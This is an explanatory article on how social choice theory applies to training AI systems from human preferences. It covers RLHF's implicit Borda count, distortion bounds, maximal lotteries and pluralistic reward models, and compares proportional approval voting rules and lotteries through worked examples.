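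The Habermas Machine uses a clone-proof voting rule to limit this problem. For reward models, Halpern and colleagues describe a correction by Ariel Procaccia and others that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble many others. The correction keeps rewards stable when near-copies appear, but someone still has to decide how to measure similarity.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters can also gain by giving false answers. If 21 of A's 60 supporters falsely say they prefer C to B, B falls to 119 points and A wins with 120. A paid rater who sees a few isolated pairs would struggle to plan this, but an organised group that knew the likely answers could try it.

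### When training reverses a unanimous preference

If everyone prefers one answer to another, the Borda count never ranks the preferred answer lower. Real reward models can rank it lower, because they calculate rewards from features of the text, so changing the reward for one answer changes the rewards for others too.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied models that add up an answer's features with fixed weights. They proved that Bradley-Terry fitting, along with a broad family of similar methods, can violate two conditions:

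- Pareto optimality: if every rater prefers one answer to another, the model must rank it higher.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if the model could produce a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, it must produce that ranking.

The proof uses three answers and a near-copy of each. The near-copy of the third answer has slightly less of one feature and slightly more of another. Everybody prefers it to the original, some because they value the second feature highly and others because they dislike the first. But the fitted weights depend mainly on the much larger differences between the three main answers, so the first feature counts for too much and the model ranks the near-copy below the original.

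Both violations occur even when the developers know every rater's full ranking, so more data would not prevent them. Fitting the model to majority choices satisfies the second condition but not the first, Pareto optimality. Ge and colleagues prove that no rule for these models can guarantee Pareto optimality if it uses only the majority's choice on each pair.

They propose a rule that meets both conditions. It fills the ranking from the top, each time choosing the answer with the most head-to-head wins among those the model can place there without contradicting a unanimous preference. They stress that their results are theoretical and that they did not aim to outperform existing methods. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) has since tested a practical algorithm on synthetic and real preferences. The algorithm violated the two conditions less often than Bradley-Terry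 fitting, but making it efficient for large numbers of answers is still an open problem.

Halpern and colleagues report that later work has extended the unanimity failure to more complex reward models. Unanimity is rare in practice, so the theorem is better read as a warning about the fitting method than as a prediction of frequent errors.

### How much satisfaction can training lose?

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study how satisfied people are on average with the trained model. They assume that each person gives every answer a value between 0 and 1, and is more likely to choose the answer they value more when the difference in value is large. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average satisfaction any permitted model could achieve to the average satisfaction the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means that people may get only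 half the average satisfaction they could have had.

Some loss of average satisfaction is unavoidable. Suppose 19% of people value one answer at 1 and all others at 0, while the other 81% value that answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. Suppose also that people choose an answer worth 0 over one worth 1 only 1% of the time. The minority nearly always chooses its favourite, but the majority cares so little that it often chooses at random. Every comparison then comes out at about 50–50, although the minority's favourite gives an average satisfaction of 0.19 and the others only 0.08. With many answers and one comparison per person, no method can identify the answer with the highest average satisfaction.

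Gölz and colleagues prove that the best possible guarantee is

(*β*/2) × (1 + e^−*β*) / (1 − e^−*β*),

where *β* measures how reliably people choose the answer they value more. An error rate of 1% corresponds to a *β* of about 4.6 and a distortion of 2.34. Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative to RLHF, achieves this guarantee.

RLHF does worse. Without the penalty for drifting from the original model, its distortion can be as high as roughly *β*, and the proven upper limit is the square of the best guarantee, or 5.5 in this case. With the penalty, distortion can grow exponentially with *β*. This can happen when most comparisons involve an answer that the original model hardly ever writes. Fitting those comparisons makes the reward model less accurate on the rare ones between answers the chatbot does write, and the penalty keeps the chatbot from switching to the popular answer.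 If developers choose pairs in certain correlated ways, distortion has no upper limit.

Gölz and colleagues proved these worst cases but did not measure losses in real chatbots. They leave open how RLHF performs when the comparisons come from the model being trained, which would avoid the mismatch in their example.

The same calculation ranks chatbots on Chatbot Arena, now LMArena, where users choose between two anonymous models' answers. The top model could therefore satisfy users less on average than a lower-ranked one. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) proposes rankings that represent large groups of like-minded users, so that someone who tries only the top few models is more likely to find a suitable one.

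### Training towards a maximal lottery

Nash learning trains a model without rewards. The model learns to win as many comparisons as possible against any competing model, often by playing against versions of itself. Without a penalty for drifting from the original model, the result is a maximal lottery, a set of probabilities for the answers such that no other set would produce the preferred answer more often than not. In the example with A, B and C, the maximal lottery always chooses A. When three answers form an evenly balanced cycle, it gives each a probability of one third.

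Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, tested this on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. They asked it for its favourite colour and trained it on 2,048 artificial comparisons for each set of preferences:

| Preferences | RLHF's answer | Lottery method's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three people: blue, red, green; two people: red, green, blue | Red almost always | Blue almost always |
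| The same without green | Blue almost always | Blue almost always |
| A cycle among three people | One arbitrary colour | Each colour about a third of the time |

The first row has the same proportions as the example with A, B and C, and RLHF again chose the Borda winner. The experiment confirms that real training can follow the theory, but it tested only one-word answers and invented raters.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues count red's victory as a failure because most people prefer blue. This assumes that the majority's favourite should win, which supporters of the Borda count dispute. A maximal lottery randomises only when majorities conflict, so when 60% of people share a favourite, it always picks that favourite and gives the other 40% no share of the outputs.

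### Several reward models that disagree as people do

Another proposal keeps the minority's view by training several reward models and giving each a weight. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) require the weights to match how people split on each pair of answers. If 60% of people prefer A to B, the models that score A above B should have 60% of the total weight. Two models would be enough in the example, one with a weight of 60% that ranks A over B over C and one with a weight of 40% that ranks B over C over A.

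Developers do not need to know who the raters are or divide them into groups, but they must keep the vote shares that majority labels discard. The first reward model learns to match these shares, and each later one learns to correct the remaining error. The team trained up to eight models on each of four datasets, starting from Meta's Llama 3 8B:

| Dataset | Pairs of answers | Average judgments per pair | Average majority |
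|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4.0 | 63% |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | 10 | 76% |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 | 74% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | 7.56 | 84% |

The judgments came from people in every dataset except PersonalLLM, where they came from other models. On prompts kept out of training, sets of two to four reward models matched the vote shares better than any single model that always takes one side could. Improvement levelled off at about six models.

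That standard is easy to meet when opinion is divided. A single model that always sides with a 63% majority ignores the other 37%. The team also had the reward models rank 100 texts for each of 50 prompts, without training a separate chatbot on each model. The rankings differed, which suggests that chatbots trained on those models would differ too.

A developer could use such a set by showing users several answers or a merged one, letting users choose a model that suits them, or picking a model at random for each request. Only random selection directly reproduces the population's disagreement, but an individual user might find it inconsistent. Halpern and colleagues add that a neutral answer or a refusal may be better on highly contested questions.

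### Different answers for different groups

The guarantee for Nash learning covers the average user, so particular groups may still fare badly. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) therefore let the probability of each answer depend on which groups the user belongs to, and these groups may overlap. They prove that their method eventually gives every group the same guarantee that Nash learning gives the whole population.

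Their first test used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people and six groups, defined by characteristics such as age and coffee expertise. The second used six answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?" Claude Haiku 4.5 rated these while playing 16 personas, and the researchers combined its ratings into 1,497 artificial respondents. Each method learned from one simulated comparison per respondent. The table shows the average distortion for the worst-served group, measured against the best single lottery for that group:

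| Method | Coffees | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| Separate lotteries for different groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Nash learning, one lottery for everyone | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| The new method without groups | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Equal chance for every option | 1.12 | 1.74 |

Choosing at random was better for the worst-served group of coffee drinkers than either method that learned one lottery for everyone. Those methods raised average satisfaction but lowered it for several groups. Random choice did badly in the second test partly because two of the six answers were wrong.

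Using groups helped about as much when the simulated raters made occasional mistakes. But the researchers chose the coffee groups partly by looking at a reserved sample of the ratings, and neither test involved training a language model. None of these experiments shows how the alternatives would work on a leading chatbot in 2026.

### One shared model or several?

In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues argue that developers should draw on social choice theory when deciding how to combine people's judgments. Developers would then choose a rule deliberately, whereas the Borda count entered RLHF as a by-product of a statistical method. The theory would not determine which rule to choose, because the conditions for a good rule conflict. Developers who write principles for a model, or let the public vote on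 them, face the same problem when those principles conflict.

Developers could also keep one shared model but collect more information from each person. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain assumptions about the structure of preferences, two comparisons per person instead of one can be enough to reveal how preferences are distributed. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses the time people take to choose as a sign of how strongly they feel. In the paper's model, adding response times recovers the population's average preference even when the raters are anonymous. A slow choice could also mean that an answer was long or hard to read, so the method would need testing on chatbot answers.

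A shared model cannot give everyone their favourite answer if those favourites differ, even with better information. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that if 60% of raters want direct answers and 40% want caveats, a shared model will serve the 40% poorly. Brodkey and colleagues give an extreme case with two equally common types of user, where each type values only one answer and the two types value different ones. Any shared model satisfies half the users on average, while a model that is given each user's type can satisfy them all.

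The case for giving different users different answers is strongest for style, because one user's short answer doesn't affect anyone else. It is weaker for political questions, because a model that adapts to each user may reinforce what they already believe. It is weaker still for requests that could endanger other people, because their safety matters as well as the user's satisfaction. A developer could therefore keep shared rules for dangerous requests while letting users choose how direct other answers should be.

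## Trade-offs between the rules, and what they allow for a single output

A developer who trains one shared model has much the same problem as a city that elects one mayor, because people disagree and there can be only one outcome. The nine cases show different ways of dealing with this.

| Case | Who supplies the options | What people submit | Rule | Output | What a minority is guaranteed | Main cost |
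|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fargo and St. Louis | Candidates who run | Approvals | Most approvals | One or two winners, or two finalists | Nothing | The result depends on where voters draw the line |
| Popular Primary | Organisers | Grades | Best median grade | One candidate | Nothing | Can overrule a large majority |
| Proportional approval voting (PAV) | Parties and voters | Approvals | Highest PAV score | A slate | Places in proportion to its size, if its members agree on enough options | Hard to compute, and rewards free-riding |
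| Method of Equal Shares | Residents | Approvals or points | Supporters buy projects from equal budgets | Funded projects | Much the same as PAV, in money | Popular projects can lose |
| Polis and Anthropic's public constitution | Participants and organisers | "Agree", "disagree" or "pass" | Highest agreement across clusters | 75 principles | A near-veto, if it has its own cluster | Contested principles drop out |
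| Community Notes | Volunteers and AI writers | Helpfulness ratings | Helpfulness that viewpoint does not explain | One note or none | A near-veto, if it is one side of the main divide | Many accurate notes never appear |
| Generative social choice | A language model | Written opinions and ratings | Equal groups, each matched to a statement | Five statements | A fitting statement for each quota of like-minded people, if the model's answers are accurate | Relies on predictions and leaves the decision open |
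| Habermas Machine | A language model | Opinions, rankings and critiques | Schulze rule | One statement | Nothing from the voting rule | A narrow majority can prevail |
| Training on comparisons | Usually a language model | Choices between two answers | Roughly a Borda count | One model | Nothing | Hides disagreement |

Only PAV, Equal Shares and generative social choice guarantee a group representation in proportion to its size, and all three select several items. When the output is a single person or text, a minority gets at most the power to block it.

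### Total approval against coverage

Proportionality has a price even when there are several places. In the example of 100 people, with ten places and without the compromise M, three slates show how much:

| Slate | Total approvals | Share of the maximum | People with nothing they approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten A statements | 600 | 100% | 40 |
| Eight A, one B, one C | 520 | 87% | 0 |
| Six A, three B, one C | 460 | 77% | 0 |

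The second slate has 80 fewer approvals than the first, but it gives 40 more people a statement they approve. The third slate, the proportional one, has 60 fewer approvals than the second and reaches nobody new. It gives B two more places because 30 people have a claim to three. If total approvals and coverage were the only goals, the second slate would be better than the third.

*Utilitarian Welfare and Representation Guarantees of Approval-Based Multiwinner Rules* (Lackner and Skowron, 2018) reaches the same conclusion in general. It constructs a rule that uses 76% of the places to cover as many people as possible and fills the rest with the most approved options. With 81 or more places, this rule has better worst-case guarantees for both total approvals and coverage than any proportional rule. The paper therefore treats proportionality as a third goal, not as the best compromise between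 the other two.

A widely acceptable option brings PAV's slate closer to the maximum number of approvals. With M available, PAV's slate has 555 approvals, or 90% of the 615 for the slate with the most approvals. Every voter approves at least one option on each slate.

### How bad it can get, and how often

The loss in total approvals can also be much larger. Suppose 30 of the 100 people approve the same ten statements, while the other 70 form seven groups of ten, each approving a single statement of its own. Approval voting gives all ten places to the statements approved by the group of 30, for 300 approvals, and the other 70 people get no statement they approve. A proportional rule has to give each small group its statement, which leaves three places for the large group. That slate has 160 approvals, 53% of the maximum.

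This is a version of an example by Lackner and Skowron, and the share of approvals lost grows with the size of the slate. With 100 places, ten people who share 100 statements and 90 people with one statement each, a proportional slate collects 190 approvals out of a possible 1,000. With *k* places, a proportional slate can collect as little as about 2/√*k* of the possible approvals. Justified representation (JR), the weakest of the guarantees for groups, is enough to cause this loss, because each small group makes up a full quota. Elkind, Faliszewski and colleagues (2021), in *The Price of Justified Representation*, prove that on large slates JR never requires a much greater loss.

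The next table compares the worst case for ten places with averages from Lackner and Skowron's experiments. Each figure is a percentage of the best that any slate could achieve. "Widest coverage" is the rule that maximises the number of people who approve at least one winner.

| Rule | Approvals, worst case | Coverage, worst case | Approvals, average | Coverage, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval voting | 100% | 10% | 100% | 84–86% |
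| PAV | Between 19% and 53% | Between 50% and 53% | 96–97% | 95–96% |
| Widest coverage | 10% | 100% | 74–81% | 100% |

The averages come from two of their four datasets. One had 364 elections based on real rankings, in which they counted each voter's top few options as approved. The other had 10,000 random elections with 50 voters, 100 candidates and 20 places. The remaining two datasets gave similar results. They left out elections in which the two goals hardly conflicted, so PAV's usual loss is probably even smaller than the averages in the table. Sequential PAV did about as well as PAV.

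Elkind and colleagues measured how much requiring JR alone, which ensures that no large, like-minded group is left out, reduces the number of approvals. They used random elections with 100 voters, 100 candidates and ten places. When voters approved candidates independently of each other, requiring JR did not reduce the number of approvals. When voters and candidates had positions on a line and voters approved those nearby, it reduced approvals by about 4%, and on a two-dimensional map by about 1.5%. Covering as many people as possible reduced them by far more, 12% to 25%.

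The worst case is therefore unusual. It occurs only when one group agrees on many options and everyone else splits into groups just large enough to claim a place. But Elkind and colleagues' random elections contain no solid blocs, while real populations sometimes do. With groups of 60, 30 and 10, the loss is 13% under JR and 23% under full proportionality, well above the averages.

Some proportional rules also leave organisers a choice, because they fill only part of the slate, as Equal Shares often does. *Completing Priceable Committees* (Brill and Peters, 2024) shows that, for a family of such rules, organisers can use the remaining places to reach the widest possible coverage. If the rule also meets a stronger form of extended JR, they can instead get close to the best guarantee on total approvals that proportionality allows on large slates.

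### No proportional rule is safe from strategy

Voters can gain under PAV by leaving a popular option off their ballots. A better proportional rule might have prevented this, but Peters (2021), in *Proportionality and Strategyproofness in Multiwinner Elections*, proves that none can. The theorem, first published in 2018, uses very weak versions of both conditions:

- Proportionality: suppose any two ballots are either identical or have no option in common. If a quota of voters approve one option and nothing else, that option wins a place.
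- Strategyproofness: no voter can remove options from an honest ballot and end up with every approved winner they had before, plus at least one more.

Approval voting is strategyproof in this sense but not proportional.

The core of the proof has three voters, three places and four options, so each voter is a quota and exactly one option loses. The table shows four of the 14 elections in the argument:

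| Election | Voter 1 approves | Voter 2 approves | Voter 3 approves | Slate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | W, X | Y | Z | W, Y, Z |
| 2 | W, X | W, Y | Z | W, Y, Z |
| 3 | X | W, Y | Z | X, Y, Z |
| 14 | W, X | Y | W, Z | W, X, Y |

In election 1, proportionality gives places to Y and Z. The third goes to W or X. The argument is the same either way, so suppose it goes to W.

Z must still win in election 2, because otherwise a voter who really approved W, X and Y could get all three by shortening their ballot. If W or Y lost, voter 2 would have only one approved winner and could get both W and Y elected by dropping W from their ballot, which recreates election 1. The slate therefore stays the same.

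In election 3, X and Z must win. If W took the third place, voter 1 in election 2, who gets only W, could drop W from the ballot and get both W and X. So the third place goes to Y. Eleven more steps of these two kinds lead to election 14, where voter 3 approves W and Z but gets only W. By dropping W, voter 3 recreates election 1 and gets both, so the rule is not strategyproof.

Peters found this argument with a program that searches for a rule meeting given logical conditions, then simplified it until a person could check it. Further steps extend it to larger elections, under these assumptions:

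- There are at least three places and more options than places.
- The number of voters is a multiple of the number of places.
- The rule always returns exactly one slate.
- No option that nobody approves can win while enough others have support. Peters added this condition in 2020, after three readers found a gap in the original proof.

The second assumption matters because the program found rules that meet both conditions in some small elections where the numbers do not divide evenly. But few organisers could rely on this exception. If proportionality also protects slightly smaller groups, those with more than *n*/(*k* + 1) of the *n* voters, and applies regardless of the other ballots, the conflict arises whenever there are at least *k*² voters, which is 100 voters for ten places.

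The theorem implies that some voter can gain by manipulation in some election, whichever proportional rule is used. It does not measure how often this happens or how easily voters would notice the opportunity. Organisers can make manipulation harder by not publishing results while people are still voting.

### With one place, PAV is approval voting

When there is only one winner, PAV gives the same result as approval voting. No voter can have a second approved winner, so each adds 1 or 0 to the PAV score, and the total is the number of approvals. Equal Shares does not help either, because the supporters of a project that costs the whole budget can afford it only if they include every voter.

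The guarantees lose their force too. Aziz (2018), in *Proportional Representation in Approval-based Committee Voting and Beyond*, notes that JR and extended JR are equivalent when there is one place. As with the core, the quota is then the whole population, so even a C statement with ten approvals satisfies both. Groups gain claims only as the number of places grows:

| Places | Quota | Places A can claim | Places B can claim | Places C can claim |
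|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 50 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 25 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 6 | 3 | 1 |

With a single output, the conflict between proportionality and strategyproofness also disappears, but only because proportionality then imposes no requirement. A group that makes up a tenth of the population is not entitled to a place until there are ten. Organisers who can choose only one thing but want to represent such a group have to divide something other than places.

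### Five ways round it

**A slate.** The organisers can publish several options instead of one and leave the final decision to somebody else.

A single text can include several views. A 200-word summary, for instance, could give C's view 20 words. This works for describing opinion but less well for instructions. For example, a report can present three positions on the voting age, but the law has to set one age.

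A group that makes the same kind of decision repeatedly can let different options take turns. PAV can plan the turns by treating ten decisions as ten places, if an option may win more than once. In the example, M would win six times and an A statement four times. The 35 people who approve both would be satisfied every time, the 40 members of B and C six times, and the 25 members of A who reject M four times. Choosing M every time would collect 750 approvals instead of 690, but those 25 people would never get anything they approve. Turns work for the theme of an annual festival. They work poorly for a bridge, which the city builds once, or for rules that people need to rely on from year to year. Groups whose turn comes late also have to trust the others to keep to the plan.

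The proportional veto core lets groups block options, which limits how bad the result can be for them but does not give them a turn or a share.

The organisers can hold a lottery that divides the probability of winning among the options. Each group then has a chance before the draw, although only one option wins.

### The lottery for 100 people

The lottery that Blair and Larson use for statements also works with approval ballots, where it maximises the product of everyone's chances of getting an outcome they approve. The product is zero if anyone has no chance, so every group that approves something gets some chance of an outcome it approves.

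Everyone who approves a B or C statement also approves M, so any probability on those statements does more good on M. The choice is therefore between M and an A statement, which wins with probability *p*. The 35 people who approve both are certain to be satisfied and do not affect the calculation. The 25 who approve only A statements have a chance of *p*, and the 40 in B and C have a chance of 1 − *p*. The rule maximises

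*p*²⁵ × (1 − *p*)⁴⁰.

The maximum is where 25/*p* = 40/(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 25/65. The A statement wins with a probability of about 38% and M with about 62%, which is close to the split under PAV, where A gets four turns and M gets six.

Both groups do better than they would if each controlled only its own share of the probability (25% and 40%), because the 35 people in between are happy either way. A maximal lottery would not randomise here, since it always picks the option that beats every other by majority if there is one.

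How much such a lottery helps depends on how often someone draws from it. A city that drew once to choose a slogan would leave either 25 or 40 of the 100 people dissatisfied. If a chatbot made a separate draw for each of 1,000 users, about 385 would see the A statement and 615 M.

### Efficient, fair or strategyproof

A good lottery should also be efficient, meaning that no other lottery improves some people's chances of getting an option they approve without reducing anyone else's. Suppose six people each approve one of two popular options and one of three less popular ones, and every combination occurs once. An equal draw among the three less popular options gives each person a one-in-three chance of an option they approve. An equal draw between the two popular ones gives each person a one-in-two chance, so the first lottery is inefficient.

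In 2021 Florian Brandl, Felix Brandt, Dominik Peters and Christian Stricker proved that no lottery rule can always be efficient, give every voter some chance of an option they approve, and be strategyproof. A rule is strategyproof if no voter can improve their own chance with a dishonest ballot. The result needs at least six voters and four options. Their computer-assisted proof uses 386 sets of ballots.

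Any two of the three properties are possible together, as these rules show:

| Rule | A statement | M | People satisfied on average | Efficient | A chance for everyone | Strategyproof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The option with the most approvals wins | 0% | 100% | 75 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Each person's 1% goes to the most popular option they approve | 25% | 75% | 71 | Not always | Yes | Yes |
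| Highest product of chances | 38% | 62% | 69 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Highest chance for the worst-off person | 50% | 50% | 67.5 | Yes | Yes | No |

The theorem's fairness condition is very weak, since even a one-in-a-million chance would satisfy it. Weakening it further therefore doesn't avoid the theorem's conclusion unless the rule gives some people no chance at all.

In a large consultation, a single voter can barely change the probabilities, so the product rule's weakness matters mainly if people organise. In a small committee whose members know each other's views, the second rule may be safer. In this example it wastes nothing, but it gives the 25 people who reject M a 25% chance instead of 38%.
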